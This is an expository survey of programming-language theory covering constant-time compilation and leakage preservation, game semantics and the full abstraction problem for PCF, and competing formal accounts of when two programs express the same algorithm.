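Some leaks are unavoidable. A login program prints one message for a correct password and another for an incorrect one, and the branch between them appears in the leakage trace. The program's specification therefore allows the trace to depend on the username and on whether the entered password matches the stored one, but on nothing else about either password.

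The formula for f also shows what a compiler has to preserve. It may change the leakage trace, as nearly every optimization does, provided that the new trace depends only on the old one. If L′ is the leakage of the compiled program and g is a fixed function, then

$$L'(u,s)=g(L(u,s))=g(f(u)),$$

so the compiled program is constant-time as well. GCC's version of the password check violates this condition if we take the source program to make every comparison regardless of the result, since one source trace then corresponds to compiled traces of different lengths.

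The condition isn't sufficient when the source language leaves choices to the compiler, such as where in memory to put a temporary array. A malicious compiler could pick an address that encodes the secret key. Conoly and colleagues therefore allow the address to depend only on what the program has already leaked. Their first attempt accidentally omitted these choices from the trace, so it required two arrays allocated one after the other, with no leak in between, to have the same address. They proved in the proof assistant Coq that a compiler from Bedrock2, a language similar to C, to RISC-V machine code preserves the property, and applied the result to several cryptographic routines. Earlier work had adapted 17 of CompCert's 20 passes, but only by treating the languages as deterministic.

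These proofs cover programs down to machine code and assume that the hardware leaks only what the trace records. Meusel warns that on some processors even single instructions can leak. Processors also predict the outcome of a branch and run instructions before that outcome is computed, which the Spectre attacks exploit. In *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (2025), Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues include such steps in the leakage. They found that both GCC and the verified compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, can turn programs secure in this stronger sense into insecure ones. They then proved that a small compiler modeled on Jasmin's preserves the property, and repaired Jasmin's checker so that programmers can fix existing code with little effort. *The Jasmin Compiler Preserves Cryptographic Security* (2025) proves a different guarantee for the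 Jasmin compiler, against attackers who use a program only through its official interface, and leaves attackers who observe leakage to later work.

Most software still goes through ordinary compilers. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) collected leaks that GCC and LLVM introduce and studied which optimizations cause them, so that developers can turn those optimizations off without modifying the compiler. Other researchers check the machine code by translating it back into a more readable language, but the translation can remove a leak that the machine code has. In *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026) built a version of the decompiler RetDec that keeps such leaks visible.

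## How does game semantics describe a program as a strategy in a dialogue?

Game semantics describes a piece of code by the requests and results that pass between it and the rest of the program, which are all that the rest of the program can observe. Each piece of code denotes a *strategy*, a rule that gives its next move at every point in this exchange. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1990s to solve a problem about PCF, a small programming language. PCF programs do one thing at a time, but the language's standard denotational semantics does not capture this restriction.

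### PCF and parallel or

PCF ("Programming Computable Functions") goes back to a 1969 manuscript by Dana Scott, and Gordon Plotkin presented it as a programming language in 1977. Its basic data are natural numbers and truth values. Programs can add one, subtract one, test for zero and branch with if-then-else, and the language has higher-order functions and recursion at every type. It uses call-by-name evaluation and has no assignments, error messages or clocks.

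In the standard model, a function type contains every function that is monotone and continuous, the two conditions behind the Myhill–Shepherdson theorem. A function is *monotone* if replacing ⊥ in an input with a proper value never changes an output already given. A function that returns false for ⊥ and true for everything else is not monotone. A monotone function is *continuous* if each finite piece of output depends on a finite part of the input. Abramsky's example of a function that is not continuous returns true for a sequence of bits that contains a 1, false for an infinite sequence of zeros, and ⊥ for a finite string of zeros, which might still continue. Returning false would require reading the whole infinite sequence.

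*Parallel or* meets both conditions. The table compares it with the two versions of "or" that PCF can express, `if a then true else b` (left-first) and `if b then true else a` (right-first).

| Input (a, b) | Left-first or | Right-first or | Parallel or |
|---|---|---|---|
| (true, ⊥) | true | ⊥ | true |
| (⊥, true) | ⊥ | true | true |
| (false, false) | false | false | false |

Parallel or is monotone because the output true in the top two rows stays true whatever value replaces ⊥. Continuity adds no further requirement, because a truth value has no infinite sequence of approximations. Yet no PCF program computes parallel or, because a program has to examine one argument first and gets stuck if that argument is ⊥.

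An interpreter gets around this by alternating between the code of a and the code of b, but a PCF function can only request a value and wait.

### The full abstraction problem

Because the standard model contains parallel or, it isn't fully abstract. Two programs show this, one for i = 0 and one for i = 1, where f is a function of two truth values:

```
T_i(f) = if f(true, ⊥) then
             if f(⊥, true) then
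                 if f(false, false) then ⊥ else i
             else ⊥
         else ⊥
```

PCF can express ⊥ as a recursive definition that only calls itself. To reach the innermost test, f must return true on both (true, ⊥) and (⊥, true). A PCF function that does so cannot begin by examining either argument, so it is constant and also returns true on (false, false). T₀ and T₁ therefore return ⊥ for every f definable in PCF, and swapping one for the other never changes the result of a surrounding program. But in the standard model, applying T₀ to parallel or gives 0 and applying T₁ to it gives 1, so their denotations differ.

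Plotkin showed that adding parallel or to the language repairs the mismatch. Cartwright, Curien and Felleisen (1994) object in *Fully Abstract Semantics for Observably Sequential Languages* that such operations take a lot of computing resources to run, are useful only for computations with no time limit, and appear in no practical language. Robin Milner changed the model instead. He built one by grouping PCF programs that are observationally equivalent, and proved that it is the only fully abstract model of its kind. This settled whether such a model exists, but Hyland and Ong (2000) remark in *On Full Abstraction for PCF* that we learn little about PCF from it that we couldn't already get from the syntax.

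Plotkin and Milner had also found that a model made of functions ordered in the usual way is fully abstract exactly when PCF programs can compute all its finite elements, the ones that a finite amount of information determines. So the *full abstraction problem* was to describe, without referring to PCF programs, the functions that they compute.

### Why the functions alone are not enough

The functions of plain truth values that PCF can express are easy to characterize. They are exactly the *sequential* ones. A function is sequential if, at each stage of the input, there is some argument whose value it needs before it can give more output. Parallel or is not sequential, because at (⊥, ⊥), where both arguments are undefined, there is no single argument whose value it needs.

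Higher-order functions resisted every such definition. Gérard Berry proposed *stability*, which requires each output to have a single smallest part of the input that accounts for it. Parallel or fails, because either argument alone accounts for its output on (true, true). But a function of three truth values that returns true on

$$(\text{true},\text{false},\bot),\qquad(\text{false},\bot,\text{true}),\qquad(\bot,\text{true},\text{false})$$

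and as little else as possible is stable. No program can compute it one step at a time, because whichever argument the program examines first is ⊥ in one of the three cases.

Ralph Loader later proved a theorem that explains the difficulty. *Finitary PCF* has truth values but no numbers, and a constant for ⊥ but no recursion. Each of its types contains only finitely many functions. There are eleven monotone functions from truth values to truth values, for example: nine that return ⊥ on ⊥, and two constants. Loader showed that no program can decide, for every type and every function of that type, whether finitary PCF can express the function. Observational equivalence in this tiny language is undecidable too. (For any single type, a finite list of answers exists, but no program can produce the right list for every type.)

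Abramsky reports an argument by Plotkin that sequentiality cannot be defined from the functions alone, using only their values and the structure of each type. If such a definition existed, it might refer to sets of functions, sets of such sets, and so on. Over a finite type all these collections are finite, so a program could check the definition by going through every case. It would then decide which functions are expressible, which contradicts Loader's theorem. The best one can hope for is therefore to characterize the processes that compute the functions.

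Berry and Pierre-Louis Curien had already tried this around 1980. Their *sequential algorithms* consist of a function together with a strategy for evaluating its arguments. For example, evaluating x + y left-first and evaluating it right-first are different sequential algorithms, but they compute the same function. Unlike the two versions of "or", the two additions are the same function even when ⊥ counts as an input, because both return ⊥ if either number is ⊥.

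That is too fine for PCF, and the model also contains higher-order algorithms that PCF can't express. One of them takes a function f of two truth values and returns true if f examines its first argument first, and false if it starts with its second. Hyland and Ong credit Curien with showing that no PCF program can do this even for the left-first and right-first versions of "or". Parallel "or" agrees with each version wherever that version returns a value, so a monotone test that returned true for one and false for the other would have to return both true and false for parallel "or". A PCF program can apply f to (true, ⊥), which gives true for left-first "or", but the program waits forever if f is right-first "or".

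In *Game Semantics*, Abramsky and McCusker identify the main obstacle to modelling sequential processes, which is that the model has to represent how each process runs, yet prevent other processes from making their output depend on those details.

### Types as games, programs as strategies

In game semantics, a type is a game between two players. *Player* is the piece of code under study, and *Opponent* is its environment, the surrounding program. They alternate moves, and Opponent starts. Some moves are *questions*, which request data, and others are *answers*, which supply it. In the game for numbers, Opponent asks for a number and Player answers with one. The strategy for 7 is to answer 7, and the strategy for ⊥ is never to answer.

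The game for functions from numbers to numbers uses two copies of the number game, one for the output and one for the input. The roles are reversed in the input copy, because the function requests its input and the environment supplies it. In the strategy for "add one", the environment asks for the output, the function asks for the input, the environment answers n, and the function answers n + 1. A constant function answers without asking for its input.

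Abramsky's main example is the program λf.λx.f(x) + 2, which takes a function f and a number x. If f squares its input and x is 3, the play goes as follows:

| Move | Made by | Where | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment | final result | question |
| 2 | Program | output of f | question |
| 3 | Environment | input of f | question |
| 4 | Program | x | question |
| 5 | Environment | x | 3 |
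| 6 | Program | input of f | 3 |
| 7 | Environment | output of f | 9 |
| 8 | Program | final result | 11 |

The environment starts by requesting the result. The program needs f(x) to compute it, so it requests the output of f. Since f is an argument, the environment plays the part of f and responds by requesting f's input. That input is x, which the environment also supplies, so the program requests x, receives 3, and copies it to the input of f. The program then receives 9 as the output of f and adds two.

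The strategy also covers plays with other arguments. If f is the function that always returns 7, the environment answers move 2 with 7 immediately, and the program answers 9 without requesting x. If f uses its input twice, moves 3 to 6 occur twice.

To apply the program to an actual squaring function, we let two strategies play against each other. The squaring strategy responds to a question about its output with a question about its input, and to the answer n with n². Move 2 is a move by Player in the game of the first program and by Opponent in the game of the squaring function, so it is exactly the question that starts the squaring strategy. Move 3 is the squaring strategy's response. Moves 6 and 7 fit together in the same way. Once the two strategies have met, we hide the moves they exchange with each other, much as Hoare conceals the noises of a vending machine. Only moves 1, 4, 5 and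 8 remain:

$$\text{result?}\quad\to\quad x?\quad\to\quad 3\quad\to\quad 11.$$

This is a play of the strategy for x² + 2. Hiding makes the semantics compositional and determines how much intension it records. Any program that requests x once and then answers x² + 2 has the same strategy, however it does the arithmetic.

The same goes for sorting, if we extend the games to lists. Selection sort and bubble sort have the same strategy when the comparison is built in and the program receives its list in a single move. If the caller supplies the comparison instead, each comparison is a question to the environment, and the strategies differ because the two sorts make different comparisons. A strategy thus records a program's exchanges with its environment but not its internal steps.

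For some higher types, the list of moves is ambiguous. The programs λF.F(λx.F(λy.x)) and λF.F(λx.F(λy.y)) differ only in whether they end by requesting x or y, and the two requests look alike because each is for the input of a function that the program has passed to F. Hyland and Ong therefore give each move a pointer to the earlier move that made it possible.

### Innocence and bracketing

Without further rules, strategies can do things that PCF programs can't. Two conditions exclude these.

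*Well-bracketing* requires each answer to belong to the most recent question that is still open. If we write questions as opening parentheses and answers as closing ones, the eight moves in the table form the string (((()))). A strategy that detects which argument a function f of two truth values examines first breaks this rule. It asks for the output of f, then gives true as the final result if the environment responds by asking for f's first argument, and false if it asks for the second. Either way, the final result answers the opening question while two later questions are still open. The strategy behaves like a program that jumps out of a function call before the call has finished.

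*Innocence* limits how much of the past a strategy can use. Suppose a language has assignments, and a program sets r to 0, calls f with the argument `r := 1; 0`, waits for f to return, and then returns r. Its result is 1 if f used its argument and 0 if it didn't. When f returns 7, the two plays are:

| f uses its argument | f ignores its argument |
|---|---|
| result? | result? |
| output of f? | output of f? |
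| input of f? | 7 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 7 | |
| 1 | |

An innocent strategy must choose each move based only on its *view* of the play, which leaves out whatever happened between its question to f and f's answer. In both plays, the view just before the last move is "result?, output of f?, 7", so an innocent strategy must make the same last move in both and can't imitate this program. No program in PCF, which has no memory cells, can imitate it either.

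Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria (2013), in *Full Abstraction for PCF*, use a different version of this condition. Their strategies are *history-free*, meaning each response depends only on the last move, which carries extra labels showing the call it belongs to. The two teams announced their results independently in summer 1993, and Hanno Nickau separately found essentially the same model as Hyland and Ong.

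### What the theorem shows

Both teams proved a *definability theorem*, which states that every finite strategy that obeys the conditions is the meaning of a program in PCF, or strictly, in PCF with a more convenient construct for distinguishing cases. They also proved that every computable strategy of this kind is the meaning of a PCF program up to observational equivalence. So the conditions, which don't mention PCF's syntax, describe just the processes that PCF programs carry out.

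The proof recovers a program from its strategy. In the example, the strategy responds to the opening question by asking for the output of f, so the program must begin with a call to f. When the environment asks for the input of f, the strategy asks for x, so the argument of the call is x. When f returns m, the strategy answers m + 2. Together, these steps give the program f(x) + 2. The procedure always ends if the strategy is finite.

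Plotkin and Milner's criterion, that a model is fully abstract if every finite element is definable, applies only to models made of functions. Strategies can differ even when the programs they describe compute the same function. For example, left-first and right-first addition are different strategies because one begins by asking for x and the other by asking for y. For a truth value x, `x` and `if x then x else x` are also different strategies, because the longer program asks for x twice. Nesting more tests can make a program ask any number of times, so there are infinitely many strategies from truth values to truth values, but only eleven functions.

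To get a fully abstract model, one has to treat two strategies σ and τ as equal whenever no test separates them:

$$\sigma\sim\tau\iff h(\sigma)=h(\tau)\ \text{ for every } h,$$

where h ranges over the innocent, well-bracketed strategies that take an argument of the right type and return a number or truth value. This step, called taking a *quotient*, makes the two additions equal.

Curien, in *Definability and full abstraction*, points out that the quotient uses nothing specific to games. Applying it to normal forms of PCF programs would also give a version of Milner's model. Curien therefore considers the definability theorem the main achievement of both papers, despite their titles. Abramsky and colleagues argue that no solution to the original problem can do much better. If we could use a model to compute the finite set of functions at each type of finitary PCF, we could also decide observational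 equivalence, which Loader showed to be impossible.

PCF programs can also be modelled by strategies that work on several things in parallel, as Castellan, Clairambault and Winskel (2015) showed in *Parallel full abstraction for PCF in concurrent Hyland-Ong games*. Their model has the same kind of definability property and also becomes fully abstract after a quotient. The two models therefore end up agreeing on what PCF programs compute, even though they describe the computation differently.

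### When programs can observe the order

The quotient is needed because PCF programs can't observe everything that strategies record. In a richer language they can observe more. Suppose memory is available, and we add these two expressions:

$$(r := 1;\ 3)\;+\;(r := 2;\ 4).$$

The sum is 7 in either order, but r ends up as 2 if the left expression ran first and 1 if the right one did. Errors also reveal the order. If x stops the program with error 1 and y with error 2, evaluating the left side first gives error 1 and evaluating the right side first gives error 2. A PCF compiler may evaluate the two numbers in whichever order is more convenient, but in a language with errors or assignments, changing the order can change the program's result.

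Cartwright, Curien and Felleisen built a semantics on this observation. Their language SPCF extends PCF with errors and with `catch` and `throw`, which let a program leave a computation early and so find out which argument a procedure examines first. With `catch` and `throw` but no errors, procedures denote sequential algorithms. Adding errors makes them denote functions again, and the semantics is fully abstract in both cases. These functions can take errors as inputs, so left-first addition sends (error 1, error 2) to error 1, and the input-output pairs alone show the order of evaluation. The order, which belongs to the intension when errors aren't inputs, is then part of the extension.

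Abramsky and colleagues call this a fine result but doubt that SPCF is still a purely functional language. Cartwright and colleagues reply in effect that PCF is the unusual language, since practical functional languages such as Scheme and Common Lisp let programs raise errors and leave computations early. They disagree about which language deserves a semantics but don't dispute each other's theorems. Cartwright and colleagues have the better case for explaining software that people use, but PCF remains the right test of how functions can interact when they exchange only values.

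Game semantics treats these extensions together. Abramsky and McCusker describe a square of four languages, each of which corresponds exactly to a set of conditions on deterministic strategies:

| Language | Conditions |
|---|---|
| PCF | innocence and bracketing |
| PCF with control (early exits) | innocence |
| PCF with state (memory cells) | bracketing |
| PCF with both | neither |

Dropping the innocence condition adds only state, because one can build every well-bracketed strategy by connecting an innocent one to the strategy for a memory cell, which always answers a read with the last value written. Definability for the larger language then follows from definability for PCF.

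Adding state makes the quotient almost unnecessary. In a version of Idealized Algol, which is roughly PCF with variables that hold plain data, two programs are observationally equivalent exactly when their strategies have the same complete plays, meaning those in which every question is answered. Abramsky comments, "Intensions become extensions!" Adding only control is not enough, and Curien notes that the model with innocent strategies and no bracketing still needs a quotient, which yields the sequential algorithms. An early exit reveals which argument a program requests first but not whether it would have requested the same argument again, whereas a memory cell can be used to count the requests.

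| Pair of programs | PCF | With errors and catch | With state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first or, right-first or | different | different | different |
| x + y left-first, x + y right-first | same | different | different |
| `x`, `if x then x else x` | same | same | different |
| Same requests and answers, different work in between | same | same | same |

The line between what a program computes and how it computes it depends on what the surrounding programs can do, even if the program itself doesn't use those abilities. Jaber and Murawski (2021) study this dependence in *Complete trace models of state and control*. They start from a language whose memory cells can store functions and whose programs can save their current position and jump back to it later. They then take these abilities away from the surrounding programs. Removing the jumps leads to the bracketing condition. Removing the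 storage of functions leads to another condition, *visibility*, which limits which earlier moves a new move may point back to.

### Counting the work in between

The last row of the table changes if the environment can also observe cost. Ghica (2005), in *Slot games*, added a special move called a *token* to the games of Hyland and Ong. A strategy plays a token whenever it does some work that the cost model counts, and when we compose two strategies and hide their exchange, the tokens stay. If squaring and adding two cost one token each, applying λf.λx.f(x) + 2 to the squaring function leaves the play

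$$\text{result?}\quad\to\quad x?\quad\to\quad 3\quad\to\quad \text{token}\quad\to\quad \text{token}\quad\to\quad 11.$$

As with a cost monad, the tokens add up under composition, but they also have a position in the dialogue, so we can tell whether the program did its work before or after requesting x. Ghica proved full abstraction for a concurrent version of Idealized Algol, using the observations from David Sands's theory of improvement, which compares the costs of programs in every context. *Slot Games for Detecting Timing Leaks of Programs* uses the model to check automatically that a program's secret inputs affect neither its public outputs nor its timing.

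Automatic checks of this kind are possible because a strategy is a set of sequences, and for some restricted languages an automaton (a simple machine that reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it) can represent the whole set. We can then compare two programs by comparing their automata. Murawski uses this approach to show that contextual equivalence, another name for observational equivalence, is decidable for part of a language with state. The same question is undecidable even for finitary PCF, which has no memory. Adding memory can make programs easier to compare because a surrounding program can then detect nearly every difference between strategies, so it is enough to compare the plays. In PCF one must also find out which differences don't matter, and by Loader's theorem no program can always do that.

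Recent work often uses *operational game semantics*, which generates the dialogue from the rules for executing a program and uses names to stand for the functions that the two sides exchange. *Contextual MetaML* (2026) applies it to a language with memory whose programs can generate and run code. One example compares an ordinary function for computing powers with a staged version, which first generates code specialized to the exponent (for the third power, something like x × x × x) and then runs it. Both programs provide a function and respond to calls to it in the same way, so their possible dialogues, or traces, are the same. Since the model is fully abstract, this proves that no surrounding program in the language can distinguish them, even though only the staged version generates code.

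## When do two programs carry out the same algorithm?

If a semantics records only how many comparisons a program makes, selection sort and bubble sort have the same meaning, and if it lists the comparisons in order, they have different meanings. Most programmers would call them different algorithms, but a semantics can't confirm this, because someone has to choose what it records. In a panel discussion published in 2001, the logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" that would settle such cases, and a conclusive argument for it. The request was the last of three problems that he described as "probably pie-in-the-sky", and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich quote it in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2008).

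Shore wanted a relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. It must be finer than "computes the same function", because insertion sort and merge sort are different algorithms, and coarser than "is the same text", because merge sort in Python and merge sort in C are the same algorithm. It must also be an *equivalence relation*, meaning that every program is equivalent to itself, the order of the two programs doesn't matter, and if P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R. An algorithm could then be a class of equivalent programs. Shore also asked for a counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis, which states that Turing machines can compute every function that is computable in the informal sense.

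### Algorithms as systems of equations

Moschovakis proposes that an algorithm is a system of recursive equations, whatever method one uses to solve it. Merge sort, for example, is the equation

$$\mathrm{sort}(u)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } |u|\le 1,\\ \mathrm{merge}(\mathrm{sort}(h_1(u)),\,\mathrm{sort}(h_2(u))) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

together with a similar equation for merge. Here |u| is the length of the list u, and h₁(u) and h₂(u) are its two halves.

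The usual alternative is to identify an algorithm with a machine. Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, asks which machine merge sort would be. A compiler can turn the equations into a machine that sorts the left half first, one that sorts the right half first, or one that sorts both at once. Nothing about merge sort favors any of these machines. Defining merge sort as the class of all machines equivalent to these doesn't help, because it is hard to define "equivalent" without saying that they all implement merge sort.

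The textbook proof that merge sort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons doesn't mention the order either. Moschovakis makes the count precise with a comparison that returns an answer for some pairs of numbers and ⊥ for the rest. For [4, 3, 2, 1], the equations still determine the sorted list if the comparison answers only for 4 and 3, 2 and 1, 3 and 1, and 3 and 2. This list therefore needs at most four comparisons, in whatever order a machine makes them. (The general bound allows eight.)

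To separate an algorithm from the notation for it, Moschovakis models it as a *recursor*, a list of functions α₀, α₁, …, αₖ that fit together like this:

$$\alpha(x)=\alpha_0(x,d_1,\dots,d_k)\quad\text{where}\quad d_i=\alpha_i(x,d_1,\dots,d_k)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,k.$$

The unknowns d₁ to dₖ may be functions, such as sort and merge. For each input x, we find the least solution of the equations by the same approximation from ⊥ that gave the factorial its meaning, and α₀ turns that solution into the output. Two recursors model the same algorithm if they are *isomorphic*, which roughly means that they differ only in the order of their equations and the labels of the objects that solve them.

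Moschovakis (1989), in *A mathematical modeling of pure, recursive algorithms*, calls a program's recursor its intension. One example there is a program that squares a number by repeated addition:

$$\mathrm{sq}(x)=\mathrm{times}(x,x),\qquad \mathrm{times}(u,v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } v=0,\\ \mathrm{times}(u,v-1)+u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If we write u + times(u, v − 1) instead, the intension stays the same, because addition is commutative. The next program, however, has a different intension:

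$$\mathrm{sq}(x)=\mathrm{time}(x),\qquad \mathrm{time}(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } v=0,\\ \mathrm{time}(v-1)+x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both programs compute 3² with the additions 0 + 3, 3 + 3 and 6 + 3, so listing their additions wouldn't distinguish them. Their recursors differ because `times` can multiply any two numbers, whereas `time` can multiply only by the original x.

Isomorphism also separates programs that many people would consider the same. Suppose one program computes g(x) twice and adds the two results, while another computes g(x) once and adds the result to itself. Moschovakis regards the second program as an optimization of the first, and so as a different algorithm, but concedes that isomorphism is a very fine relation. Practical work would need coarser relations that still hold after simple optimizations. An advantage of isomorphism is that a program can check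 it. Moschovakis later gave a simple proof that sameness of intension, unlike sameness of function, is decidable for recursive programs.

### Algorithms as machines

Yuri Gurevich still models algorithms as machines, but he lets their states be as abstract as the algorithm requires. A state of an *abstract state machine* is a mathematical structure, a set with some functions on it, so it can contain numbers, lists or graphs without coding them as symbols on a tape. Programs consist of updates such as `x := x − y`, which a programmer can combine in parallel or make conditional with if-then-else.

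Gurevich describes a step-by-step algorithm by its states, its initial states, and a transition function that takes each state to the next. Each transition may depend on only a bounded part of the state. Two algorithms are *behaviorally equivalent* if they have the same states, initial states and transition function. Gurevich proved that every step-by-step algorithm is behaviorally equivalent to some abstract state machine. This result supports a possible counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis, namely that an abstract state machine can express any algorithm at its natural level of abstraction.

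Behavioral equivalence ignores how a machine works out a single step. For example, a decision tree might have 63 yes-or-no questions on six levels, with each answer determining the next question. One program can start at the top and reach a result by asking six questions, one on each level. Another can ask all 63 and look up the combination of answers in a table with 2⁶³ entries. If each program does all this in one step, they are behaviorally equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that anyone who cares about the difference should write the machines so that the state records each question, and then the programs are no longer equivalent.

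In other ways the relation is too fine. Renaming the variable x to z changes the set of states, so the new program isn't behaviorally equivalent to the original. Blass and colleagues therefore reject Udi Boker's suggestion that behavioral equivalence captures the intuitive notion of an algorithm.

### Is any machine merge sort?

Blass and Gurevich (2002), in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, reply that Moschovakis's argument covers only machines that go through a single sequence of states. Their own machine for merge sort has many agents. An agent sorting a list creates two new agents, one for each half, waits for both results, and creates another agent to merge them. A merging agent compares the two front numbers, removes the smaller one, and passes the rest to a new merging agent. For [4, 3, 2, 1], seven agents sort and seven merge. Agents that aren't waiting for a result may act in any order,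 so this one machine can sort the left half first, sort the right half first, or alternate between them. It makes four comparisons on this list, and its general bound agrees with Moschovakis's.

Blass and Gurevich also object that the equations alone are a specification, not an algorithm. Someone could "implement" the equation for sort by using quicksort and checking that the results satisfy the equation. One could also work from the bottom up, sorting all lists of length one, then all lists of length two, and so on until reaching the given list. This is the usual way to construct the least solution of such equations, and it does sort by splitting and merging, but it exceeds the bound on comparisons. For a list of the numbers 1 to 4, it makes twelve comparisons just to sort the lists of two different numbers, while the bound for the whole sort is eight.

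Moschovakis separately defines which machines implement a recursor, and the bottom-up method apparently doesn't satisfy that definition. Blass and Gurevich respond that they would call a recursor with enough added conditions to exclude unintended methods an algorithm, and would expect an abstract state machine to express it. They suspect that the two sides use "algorithm" or "machine" in different senses. This seems right, since both sides agree that merge sort requires splitting and merging and leaves the order of the halves open, but disagree about whether the rules for using the equations belong to the algorithm or to the definition of an implementation.

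### Algorithms as classes of programs

Noson Yanofsky followed the form of Shore's request more closely, by starting with programs and grouping them. As Blass and colleagues report, Yanofsky considered only programs that build primitive recursive functions in fairly standard ways, and listed situations in which two of them should count as equivalent. For example, two programs might be equivalent if they run the same three functions in the same order but group them differently. An algorithm is then a class of equivalent programs. These classes have pleasant algebraic properties, but Yanofsky doubted that the list was complete, and wrote that whether two programs are the same "is really a subjective decision".

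Blass and colleagues argue that Shore's relation doesn't exist. In 2002 Blass and Gurevich still hoped for one mathematical model of all algorithms. The two positions are compatible, since a model that can describe every algorithm needn't determine when two descriptions are of the same algorithm.

### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

One of their main examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Here are two versions, where rem(y, x) is the remainder of y divided by x. Each repeats its step until it produces an output.

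```
Division:      if rem(y, x) = 0 then output := x
               else do in parallel x := rem(y, x), y := x

Subtraction:   if x < y then y := y − x
               else if y < x then x := x − y
               else output := x
```

A variant of the division version replaces the remainder with the distance from y to the nearest multiple of x. For x = 5 and y = 13, the remainder is 3, because 13 is 3 more than 10, but the distance is 2, because 13 is closer to 15. The three versions then run as follows, and all of them output 1:

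| Version | Values of (x, y) | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Division | (5, 13), (3, 5), (2, 3), (1, 2) | 3 |
| Nearest multiple | (5, 13), (2, 5), (1, 2) | 2 |
| Subtraction | (5, 13), (5, 8), (5, 3), (2, 3), (2, 1), (1, 1) | 5 |

Are the subtraction, division and nearest-multiple versions one algorithm, two or three? People call both the division version and the nearest-multiple version "the Euclidean algorithm", although what Euclid wrote was closer to the subtraction version. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who can subtract but not divide can carry it out. Blass and colleagues think competent people can reasonably disagree, and sometimes have a motive to. The inventor of an algorithm is more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the two versions are the same.

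The answer also depends on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. Here are four things that one might require to match:

| What has to match | Which versions count as one algorithm |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values (x, y) | None |
| The smaller number, each time it changes | Division and subtraction |
| How fast the number of updates grows | Division and nearest multiple |
| The reason the output is correct | All three |

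The smaller number goes through 5, 3, 2, 1 in the division and subtraction versions, but through 5, 2, 1 in the nearest-multiple version. This record would suit someone who regards division as repeated subtraction and doesn't care how many subtractions there are. The number of updates matters to a programmer running the algorithm on large numbers. If x is 1 and y is a million, the subtraction version makes 999,999 updates, while the other two give their output at once. In general, the number of updates in those two grows at most logarithmically with the inputs. A proof of correctness relies only on the fact that each update replaces a number by its difference from a multiple of the other, which leaves their common divisors unchanged.

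A mathematician may use a still more general standard and treat Euclid's algorithm for numbers and its version for polynomials as one algorithm. Both work because division leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor, where the size of a polynomial is its degree. Someone who wants to extend the algorithm to new kinds of objects will look for the same property in them.

Blass and colleagues give another example in which whether two programs carry out the same algorithm depends on the purpose. Suppose that programs for f and g each run in time proportional to the length of their input and use memory proportional to its logarithm. One way to compute f(g(x)) is to compute g(x) and store it, which is fast but can take a lot of memory. Another is to rerun the program for g whenever the program for f needs another character of g(x), which saves memory but can take quadratic time. These are two algorithms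 if the limits on time and memory are strict, but the difference may be an implementation detail if quadratic time is fast enough.

Translating every program into a simple language and comparing the results does not avoid such choices. On a Turing machine that writes numbers in unary, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions can turn into the same program. If the two versions are different algorithms, that program expresses both, and the relation "expresses the same algorithm" would fail even between a program and itself. Blass and colleagues therefore use abstract state machines, which can treat division as a single operation.

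### Chains of small changes

Blass and colleagues argue that even if one person judges which programs are the same, with one fixed purpose in mind, the judgments may not form an equivalence relation. They return to the decision tree with 63 questions. For each k from 1 to 63, a program first asks the first k questions, level by level. It then uses a table of size 2ᵏ to find out how far down the tree the answers lead, and continues from there one question at a time. For k = 1, this is the ordinary program, which asks six questions. For k = 31, the program asks all the questions on the first five levels and one on the last, 32 in total. For k = 63, it asks all 63.

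The program for k + 1 makes at most one more query than the program for k, and a person could reasonably call them two implementations of one algorithm. But if every program is equivalent to the next, then by 61 applications of transitivity the first is equivalent to the last, even though those two look like different algorithms. This is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

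A similar chain leads from merge sort to insertion sort. Andreas Blass puts graded exam papers in alphabetical order by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks in pairs. If every stack contains one paper, this is merge sort. If one stack contains all the papers, it is insertion sort. For 64 papers, the largest possible number of comparisons is:

| Papers per stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
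|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 321 | 321 | 337 | 409 | 605 | 1,055 | 2,016 |

Blass chose the stack size for convenience. Some people intuitively feel that neighboring methods in the table aren't really different. The links in this chain are weaker than those in the decision tree, since the last one removes merging. Quicksort provides a smoother chain. Its usual implementation leaves sublists of M or fewer items unsorted and finishes them with one pass of insertion sort. For any fixed list length, increasing M by one at a time eventually turns quicksort into insertion sort.

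### What the argument rules out

We can easily define relations that avoid the paradox by recording something about each program and calling two programs equivalent if their records are equal. Any such relation is an equivalence relation because equality is one. The record could be the program's outputs, the resources it uses on every input, its traces, or its recursor up to isomorphism. All 63 decision-tree programs count as different algorithms if we record which queries each program makes, but as the same algorithm if we record only the outputs.

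The paradox arises because people tolerate small differences when they say "the same algorithm". "Differs by at most one question" isn't an equivalence relation, because small differences add up. Any equivalence relation that separates k = 1 from k = 63 has to separate some k from k + 1, and no choice of k looks right. This is strong evidence against the kind of relation Shore wanted, one that both captures ordinary usage and has a conclusive argument behind it, but not against a relation defined for a stated purpose. Blass and colleagues expect worthwhile notions of sameness to be defined in this way, with different notions for different purposes.

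A stated purpose can break a chain, as in the exam-paper example. Suppose we care about how the number of comparisons grows with the number of papers, n. If the stack size stays fixed as n increases, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log n, as for merge sort. If the number of stacks stays fixed, it grows in proportion to n², as for insertion sort. With stacks of about √n papers, it grows in proportion to n^1.5. Having the same growth rate is an equivalence relation that puts these methods into three classes. The seven methods in the table form a chain only because n is always 64 there. As Blass and colleagues note, increasing the stack size step by step never reaches insertion sort if n isn't fixed.

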